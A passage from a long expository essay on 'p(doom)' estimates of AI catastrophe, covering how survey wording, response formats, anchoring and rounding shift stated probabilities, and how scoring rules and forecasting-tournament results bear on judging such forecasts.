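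The 17% is valuable because of the team's record on other forecasts. The Cosmos Institute similarly argues that calibration is a property of a forecaster's overall practice, not of any single estimate. Alexander's 20% expresses a belief just as clearly, but nobody has comparable evidence that it is a good number to act on.

Alexander likens citing Bengio's 20% to citing climatologists' belief in global warming. A listener learns from either one that a well-informed person found the arguments convincing, though neither is itself an argument. But the comparison is imperfect because AI researchers agree with each other less than climatologists do, so a listener who defers to Bengio needs some reason not to defer to LeCun.

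Alexander replies to the objection that people know too little about AI to have a probability at all by arguing that someone with zero knowledge should say 50%. That figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if one assumes all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if one assumes this of face areas, and 1/8 if one assumes it of volumes. Similarly, someone equally ignorant about extinction, permanent subjugation and a good future might give each a third. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the 50%, since he thinks everyone knows enough to move away from it. For example, most technologies haven't destroyed the world, although AI seems likelier to do so than a minor invention such as a new nutcracker.

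The Cosmos Institute has a more radical objection, that p(doom) is unfalsifiable. If someone says 30%, no outcome would show that they were wrong. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Outcomes can give stronger evidence against extreme probabilities with near deadlines. If one person gives extinction by 2036 a 99% chance and another gives it 10%, survival would favor the second forecast by a factor of 90, because the first gave survival a 1% chance and the second gave it 90%. A probability that is far too low could not be tested this way, because nobody would be left after an extinction to compare the forecast with the outcome.

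### Whether the question is worth asking

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike being asked for a probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "numbers should come from numbers", and advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for their p(doom). The answer would probably reveal more about how they think the danger works. But other LessWrong users wanted to know whose policy he meant, and what to answer if several measures would work only in combination. One asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50%, 10% or 1%, so answering the policy question would still involve a probability.

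Another critic on LessWrong calls p(doom) a "dumb meme", partly because it does not show what a person has learned. The critic imagines a man who, for no good reason, starts with odds of 99 to one that humanity will die out in his lifetime. He then reads about a promising alignment technique and moves to nine to one. If someone asks for his p(doom), he will say 90% and sound like a pessimist, even though what he read cut his odds of doom by a factor of 11.

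The same critic thinks forecasting is the wrong approach to matters that people decide together. Telling a spouse that there is an 8% chance of divorce may raise that chance, and a government that predicts its rivals will race ahead gives them a reason to do so. Others replied that one person's actions barely affect the risk from AI, so most people can forecast it as they would the weather. That seems right, except for people such as the head of an AI company, whose decisions may affect the risk.

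Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his show *Doom Debates*, concedes that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if nearly everyone were somewhere between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He thinks the answer gives only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, but that this bit is important. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira thought this largely explained their disagreement about policy. Views on policy might also influence the number, since someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to give a low one.

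*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that a p(doom) is of little use between people who know the arguments, but recommends it for everyone else. An outsider who hears that a Nobel laureate gives AI a high chance of killing everyone may ask why, and the conversation can move on to reasons. The post also treats an answer below 1% from someone at a leading AI company as a sign that they probably don't know the arguments. That inference looks unsafe, because the median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4% after months of hearing the arguments from people who believed them.

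Outsiders may also misread a stated probability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only if the number were about a thousand times lower.

### When a rough number is enough

Whether 15% is alarming depends partly on what someone is deciding. Any proposed measure has a *decision threshold*, the probability of catastrophe above which the measure is worth taking. If every plausible probability is on the same side of the threshold, the person deciding does not need to settle on one.

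In the simplest case, the expected benefit of a safety measure is the probability of catastrophe, times the share of that probability it removes, times the value of what would be lost. Suppose a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. It is considering a testing programme that costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk, and a pause in AI development that costs $10 trillion and removes half.

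| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit of the testing programme (cost: $1 billion) | Expected benefit of the pause (cost: $10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.4% | $4 billion | $0.2 trillion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $5 trillion |
| 30% | $300 billion | $15 trillion |

The threshold is 0.1% for the testing programme and 20% for the pause. People whose estimates are 0.4%, 10% and 30% should all support the testing programme, so they need to resolve their differences only before deciding on the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like the testing programme, which make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their advice asked whether a policy should also help if the risk is high. Someone whose estimate is 30%, for example, could support the testing programme and still think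 it hopelessly inadequate.

The thresholds also depend on how much the loss is valued. If the government counted future generations and raised the loss a thousandfold, the threshold for the pause would fall from 20% to 0.02%, and even the median superforecaster's estimate would justify the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. If the loss is large enough, almost any p(doom) would justify the same drastic action.

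All of this assumes that the pause reduces the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development increases the risk, the pause is a mistake at every probability in the table, and a worse mistake at higher probabilities.

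## How wording and response format change the answer

The $1 billion testing programme in the last example is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A survey that accompanied the XPT suggests that whether an estimate is above 0.1% can depend on how researchers ask for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them some of the tournament's questions. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which fell between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, at first wondered whether his team had learned anything by asking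 the experts.

The researchers then asked the same people again, using a different form. It opened with about ten events of known probability, including tails on a fair coin (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

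The median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. A testing programme with an expected benefit of $20 billion at the higher probability would have an expected benefit of about $33,000 at the lower one.

### What lowered the public's answers

The second form differed from the first in at least two ways: respondents saw examples of rare events before they answered, and they wrote 1 in X instead of a percentage. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell from this design how much of the fall each one caused. Researchers could find out by dividing a new sample into four groups, one for each combination of examples or no examples and percentages or 1 in X. Varying the examples would also help, since dice rolls and shared birthdays wouldn't direct people's attention to tiny probabilities as lightning does.

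Research suggests that asking for a probability in the form "1 in X" could by itself lower answers a little. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people judged a chance to be larger when they read it as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". In the paper's own first three studies, participants received £1 and chose between losing 5 pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance of losing was written as 1 in 20. If 1 in 20 sounds riskier than 5%, someone answering in the 1 in X format will need a larger X, and so a smaller probability, to express the same level of worry.

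But the effect is modest. It persisted when Pighin and colleagues raised the certain loss to 6 pence and disappeared when they raised it to 7. A bias that an extra 2 pence can cancel is unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold drop. Other experiments have found a bias in the opposite direction. When people could win by drawing a red jelly bean, they preferred a tray with 30 red beans out of 100 to one with 3 out of 10. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments with weather forecasts in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than whether the presentation suited people's decisions.

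Some respondents may have misused the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the larger risk because 700 is the larger number. Anyone who made that mistake on the second form would have entered a huge X to express great alarm. There is no sign that many people did, but a few such answers would have lowered the median slightly.

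The examples probably had a larger effect, through *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number a person has just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiment on anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the United Nations.

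Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may, when shown a box marked "%", think of everyday percentages, which are mostly between 1 and 99, and choose one near the bottom. After reading the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president, the same person would start from odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. On this explanation, both answers mean "very unlikely" on the scale the person has in mind. The "%" box also suggests a range, so the percentage is no more natural than the other answer.

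Karger's team later removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents then chose the lowest remaining number. Karger was unsure whether these respondents were badly calibrated or were simply trying to say that they thought the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers show where they would rank extinction on the list but provide almost no information about its probability.

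Examples can also raise an estimate, and sometimes improve it. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Lightning served as a *reference event*, an event whose known frequency gives people a scale for judging other events. It helped because Rodriguez knew something about how deaths from stings compare with deaths from lightning, but hardly anyone has similar knowledge of how the chance of extinction by AI compares with the chance of a particular baby becoming president.

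The relative size of the public's answers changed much less than their absolute size. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes of extinction on the first form and 50% on the second. (A ratio of medians need not match the ratio a typical respondent had in mind.) Polls that don't ask for probabilities also suggest that people's relative judgments are fairly stable. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), British adults named the three causes they thought most likely to make humanity extinct within 100 years, without a list to choose from. About 9% named AI and 10% natural disasters, and the order of the risks was similar to that in an earlier YouGov poll that used a different method.

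### Whether experts would move as far

People often cite surveys of experts as a reason to take AI risk seriously, so it matters whether experts would also lower their estimates by several orders of magnitude. Tegan McCaslin, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, doubts that they would. Speaking only for herself in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, she wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. She thought it was smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public.

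In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and the median expert put it at 0.02%. Both groups were evidently willing to give tiny percentages when they thought them right, so their much higher numbers for 2100 are unlikely to come only from a habit of keeping answers between 1% and 99%.

But even a smaller effect could be very large. Another participant in the discussion supposed that the new format would lower superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten thousandfold, both far smaller drops than the public's. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not yet tried the new format on either group. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, knew of no other study that had found the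 effect.

Grace's respondents answer in percentages, and in the AI Impacts FAQ she considers the suggestion that they write 5% when they mean something minuscule. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5%. She adds that if 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what the many people who wrote 10% or 50% meant.

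Her point about whole numbers counts against the idea that people round a tiny probability up, but it is weaker against anchoring, which doesn't require anyone to have a tiny probability in mind. A respondent might think only "unlikely, but worth worrying about" and choose 5% because it sounds about right. Answers of 10% or more, which 41% to 51% of respondents gave depending on the version of the question, are harder for critics to explain. Someone who thought the outcome extremely unlikely would have little reason to answer 50% on any scale.

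Grace's last argument is that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about AI would give lower probabilities, because they would already have come across such examples. But respondents who had thought a lot about it gave similar or slightly higher probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who find AI frightening are more likely to spend years thinking about it, so their high estimates could be the reason they thought about it so much.

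### Three versions of the same question

The AI Impacts survey tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning each researcher one of three versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2023 results were as follows.

| Version of the event | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
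| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction. Another is people using AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its mean estimate was higher and its median was twice as high.

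Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual broke the rules of probability. The incoherence is between groups, which matters because random assignment should have made their beliefs nearly identical on average. Given how widely the answers varied, chance would produce a 3.2-point gap between the means in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per version, also produced medians of 5% and 10%, with means almost five points apart.

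Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in 1982 among 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though their scenario required both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. The phrase "human inability to control" may likewise make extinction easier to believe by supplying a reason for it, much as listing separate causes can raise people's estimate of a total.

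Some respondents may also have misread the question. The sentence about inability to control AI is long and awkward, and a hurried reader could take it to ask how likely extinction is *if* people can't control AI. A higher number would be a sensible answer to that question.

A larger but less discussed discrepancy involves another question in the survey. Nearly all respondents were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run result, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, compared with 14–19% for the versions in the table. One would expect the mean to be at least as high, because respondents were told to assume that such machines will arrive and because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad result.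 Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, but the number of options may also have lowered the answers.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated this effect in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions are equivalent, but answers to the first leaned towards 1/2 and answers to the second towards 1/7. People seemed to start by dividing the probability equally among the possibilities they had in mind, then adjust too little. In the AI Impacts survey, an equal split would give extinction 50% if people considered only whether it will happen, but 20% if they divided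 their probability among five outcomes.

Grace reads the similar medians as a sign that researchers' views are robust, which is fair if the claim is that the typical researcher doesn't consider the risk negligible. But a good measurement should also change when something relevant changes, and adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two points. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within those 100 years, or they may answer 5% whenever a possibility seems remote and dreadful, with or without a deadline.

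### Asking for a date

Wording has an even larger effect on researchers' forecasts of when AI will overtake people. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about *full automation of labor*, which is possible when machines could do the same for every occupation. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys.

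Grace and colleagues don't know why. The wording differed slightly, in that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case may have pushed their dates back. When the team tested the questions, it also seemed possible that some people thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or imagined employers actually replacing their staff, though the question was about technical feasibility.

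The gap matters for p(doom) because many people think the danger begins when machines reach this level. A forecaster might give a 20% chance of catastrophe once they do. By the survey's dates for tasks, machines are more likely than not to reach it before 2100, so the forecaster's risk of catastrophe by then is above 10%. Using the dates for occupations lowers that risk to below 10%, even though the forecaster's view of how dangerous such machines are hasn't changed.

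The survey also varied the response format. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of machines reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the rest for the probability that machines would reach the milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should be able to give that answer in either format. But the first group put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

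Earlier rounds of the survey had shown the same tendency. Grace and colleagues can't say which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The widely quoted date of 2047 partly reflects that choice. It would have been earlier if everyone had supplied years. Forecasting researchers have begun to compare the two formats directly. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) distinguish a probability format, in which people divide their probability among preset ranges, from a quantile format, in which they name the values themselves.

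Sometimes a change of wording changes which question is being answered, and the people who report the result overlook this. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated expert survey, asked panelists about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Because it may be hard to say objectively whether such a scenario has come true, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose it as the closest match to what happened. The average prediction was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and changed the text after a critic objected, according to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

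A predicted share can differ a good deal from a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her predicted share should be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%, rather than 10%.

### Rounding

Most people round the probabilities they state, some more coarsely than others. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. People mostly answered in multiples of five, except near 0% and 100%, where they used steps of one percentage point. Manski and Molinari used each person's answers to a whole set of questions to estimate how coarsely that person rounds. If someone answers 10% to one question and 43% to another, the first answer probably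 means something close to 10%. If all of a person's answers are multiples of ten, 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%.

If hardly anyone writes 6%, 7% or 8%, the AI Impacts median can't move gradually from 5% to 10% and will jump when a modest number of people shift their answers. The version of the question about loss of control has twice the median of the general version, but its mean is only a fifth higher. The means are probably the better guide to how much the wording mattered.

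Rounding distorts stated probabilities most when they are near zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that about 3–6% of XPT forecasts on several extinction questions were exactly 0%, and that at least two-thirds of these came from superforecasters. Taken literally, a forecast of 0% means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero. It seems more likely that these forecasters thought the chance was too small to bother writing out. But 0.01% and one in a trillion both round to 0%, and they have very different implications for policy.

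### Fifty-fifty as "I don't know"

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people who say "fifty-fifty" often mean that they have no idea. They found that people answered 50% more often when they had to produce a number themselves than when they chose from a numbered scale. A considered estimate should not depend on the layout of the scale, so this difference suggests that some answers of 50% are not considered estimates.

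Problems with stated probabilities are easiest to see when the true risk is known. When a large US survey asked teenagers for the chance that they would die within the next year, the average answer was almost 19%, while the true figure was less than 0.1%. Many of them wrote 50%, but it is hard to believe that so many thought they were as likely to die as to survive.

A few such answers can raise an average considerably. If one in ten of the AI Impacts respondents, whose mean answer was 16.2%, had written 50% because they had no idea, leaving them out would lower the mean to 12.4% but barely affect the median. Scott Alexander's view that a person with zero knowledge should say 50% makes the problem worse, because a respondent who follows his advice gives the same answer as one who weighed the evidence and found it evenly balanced.

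One remedy is to tell people what the number means. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, included instructions that an event is 50% likely if it is as likely to occur as not. Another is to let people decline to give an estimate. In YouGov's *Extinction* (2022), a poll of US adults, 31% answered "Not sure" to a question about human extinction, more than chose any other option. Many of them would have given a number if the form had offered only a percentage box.

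### The answers on offer

Surveys often ask people to choose from a set of ranges, called *bins*. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1985 that the bins influence the answer even when people are reporting their own habits. They asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's options started at "up to two and a half hours" and continued beyond four hours. In the first group, 16% reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described an ordinary viewer, and placed themselves in relation to it.

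A p(doom) is far harder to recall than how much television one watched in an evening, so respondents may take cues from the answer options. An estimate of 3% seems as low as anyone need go if the lowest bin is "0–10%", but alarmist if the bins run from one in a billion to 1%. Readers of survey results therefore need to see any bins that respondents were offered.

Fox and Robert Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) again found that people leaned towards giving each bin an equal probability. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, which fits McCaslin's expectation about AI experts. But specialists in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, still showed it.

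Even a scale with no bins can distort an answer. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with specialists in oesophageal cancer, who had to mark all their probabilities for one variable on the same horizontal line, labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors disliked having so little to go by, and they tended to space their marks so that the line looked neat. They had just as much trouble with other methods. The disease is so rare in the Netherlands that they struggled to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, and they found it hard to compare a medical outcome with a lottery.

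### Whether there was a belief to measure

A framing effect has two possible explanations: people may have a settled belief, which one or both formats measure badly, or they may have no settled belief and form an answer when they see the question. Someone who knows her weight in pounds may give a poor answer in kilograms, but she will correct it when she sees a conversion table. If she has to guess the weight of an airliner in both units, the table can help her make the two estimates agree, but it can't help her choose which one to keep.

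Researchers could show each of the 912 graduates both of their answers, explain that 2% is 600,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million, and ask which they stand by. If most people chose quickly, gave reasons and made the same choice a month later, the format they rejected was at fault. If they chose a number in between, or whichever number they had seen last, neither answer measured anything stable. Researchers could also check whether the people who gave the highest percentages gave the smallest values of X. A distorting format can shift everyone's answer and still preserve the order, but the order would not survive if people invented a new number each time.

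Karger recommends that anyone using the XPT's probabilities in a model allow for more uncertainty, because no one knows how much the method affected the numbers. This is good advice if people have beliefs that the method distorts. If they had no belief before they were asked, wider error bars won't help much, because there is no true value for them to contain. The forecasts might still be useful as guesses, but they wouldn't measure what people already thought.

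How well a stated probability reflects a settled view probably varies from person to person. Christiano admits that his estimates swing from day to day, which suggests a real view with a good deal of noise around it, and no plausible change of format would bring him to 1 in 30 million. It is less clear what many of the AI Impacts respondents had in mind. Grace reports that researchers who had thought "very little" or only "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This shows, as she argues, that enthusiasts for AI safety aren't driving the result. But the survey defined "very little" as "I can't remember thinking about this". A researcher who chose that option and then wrote 5% was probably forming a view for the first time, and the published median gives that answer the same weight as a 5% from someone who had studied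 the question for years.

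## Checking stated probabilities against outcomes

A probability that someone made up on the spot could be a better forecast than one that someone reached after years of study. For most subjects, researchers can check how accurate a person's forecasts are by collecting many of them and later comparing them with what happened.

### Grading a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 60% chance on Bashar al-Assad losing the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. If he had lost it, the score would have been (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. He was still president when the deadline passed, so the score was (0 − 0.6)², or 0.36. That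 one result is weak evidence about the forecaster, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. An average over many questions is more informative.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster's credence is *q* and she states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Using the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference looks reasonable but lacks this property. Someone with a credence of 10% would expect a score of 0.1 + 0.8*p* and would do best by stating 0%.

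The *logarithmic score*, another proper scoring rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The forecast about Assad scores ln 0.4, or −0.92, and a perfect forecast scores zero. The two rules differ most at the extremes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who said 0% would score minus infinity, and no later success could make up for it. Friedman and colleagues had to treat 0% as 1% and 100% as 99% when they used this rule, because 19% of their forecasts were either 0% or 100%.

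A good average score requires both calibration and *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three people give probabilities for the same 20 events, five of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast for questions 1–10 (four events happened) | Forecast for questions 11–20 (one event happened) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Ben | 40% | 10% | 0.1650 |
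| Carla | 80% | 30% | 0.2650 |

Ann gave every event a 25% chance and a quarter of them happened, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone work out which events to prepare for. Ben is also calibrated, and he separates the likelier events from the others, which improves his score by 0.0225. Carla separates them just as well and gets the same improvement, but her probabilities are much too high. This worsens her score by 0.1, so she scores worse than Ann overall.

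Carla's forecasts are more useful than her score suggests. Anyone who has seen her record can read her 80% as 40% and her 30% as 10%, and will then do as well as Ben. If AI researchers had this kind of record for catastrophes, readers could correct the researchers' p(doom)s in the same way. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a researcher's 10% should count as 10%, 1% or 30%.

### Why small probabilities are hard to test

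Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster says 5%. By the formula above, the error adds (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. Saying 54% when the true probability is 50% adds the same amount, although the first forecaster overstated the danger fivefold and the second only slightly. The logarithmic rule distinguishes these errors better, adding about 0.025 to the expected penalty for the first and 0.003 for the second.

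Luck can easily hide a difference this small. If the forecaster answers 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case anyone who said 0% every time gets the best score. The expected score gap between a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 5% reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 100 questions. Forecasters can be tested on that many questions about coups or bank failures, but not about human extinction.

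Survival is strong evidence only against forecasts of near-certain extinction. If one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, ten safe years multiply the odds favouring the first forecaster over the second by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. A reader who initially thought both equally likely to be right would then give the first a 48% chance of being right and the second 52%. If both repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take about 24 safe decades for the odds against the first to reach ten to one.

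### What precision is worth

The largest published record of individual forecasts is about geopolitics. Friedman and colleagues begin with the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Many foreign policy analysts still avoid numbers because they think world politics is too complicated for precise numbers to be meaningful.

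To test whether the exact numbers were false precision, the researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. If the exact numbers added no information, rounding them should not have made the scores worse.

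| Number of bins | Wording with about the same precision | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that…" | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | Seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" | 2% | 40% |

Rounding made the scores worse in every case, and the best forecasters lost the most. On the median question, rounding to two bins raised the superforecasters' score by 142%, a figure that is so large partly because their scores were close to zero to begin with. These results are good evidence that a precise probability can add information to words even for an event that can't be repeated, such as North Korea testing a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

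But the results are less encouraging at the low end of the scale, where most p(doom)s are. When Friedman and colleagues changed all forecasts of 14% or less to about 7%, the median score for forecasters as a whole improved by 0.5% under the Brier rule and 7.5% under the logarithmic one. So on a typical question, differences such as that between one person's 1% and another's 12% made the forecasts slightly less accurate. The average Brier score worsened by 3.4%, however, so those differences were valuable on some questions. Superforecasters' low probabilities were informative on either measure.

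The study can't show whether anyone, even a superforecaster, can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk, the XPT's two groups' estimates for extinction from AI. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bins, each about nine percentage points wide, so both risks fall in the lowest bin. The volunteers were also forecasting over short periods, on average 76 days before the question closed.

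Friedman and colleagues also looked at who benefited from using finer distinctions. An hour of training in probability helped, and so did working in a team. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for overall skill. Most respondents to AI surveys are well educated, but a questionnaire gives them no training in probability and no feedback.

### The tournament's first results

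The XPT asked about much longer periods than 76 days, and some of its questions now have answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The four AI results below were all higher or came sooner than most participants had expected in 2022. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

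| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' expectations about AI over the superforecasters'. The correct factor is much smaller because the results all depend on how fast AI was improving overall. But even the olympiad result alone favours the experts by almost four to one, which is far stronger evidence than ten years of survival could provide about a 10% forecast of extinction.

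Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse on subjects other than AI. Their AI results therefore don't show that they are better forecasters. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the machines removed 10,000. Someone who always expects technology to advance quickly would have shown the same pattern of results without knowing much about AI or hydrogen.

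Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually, neither group's members beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that predicts no change does very well on such questions until something goes badly wrong.

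The institute had hoped to use the short-run results to judge whose views on long-run risks deserve more trust. Its researchers divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' beliefs about the risks up to 2100. They found no significant correlation between accuracy and concern for any of the risks. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

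This result means that a reader can't currently choose between a 0.4% forecast and a 12% forecast by asking who has been more accurate so far. It doesn't support anyone's p(doom) or prove that accuracy is irrelevant. Participants differed very little in accuracy, and 38 questions measure such differences poorly, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. Few of the questions had much to do with how an AI catastrophe might happen.

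### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

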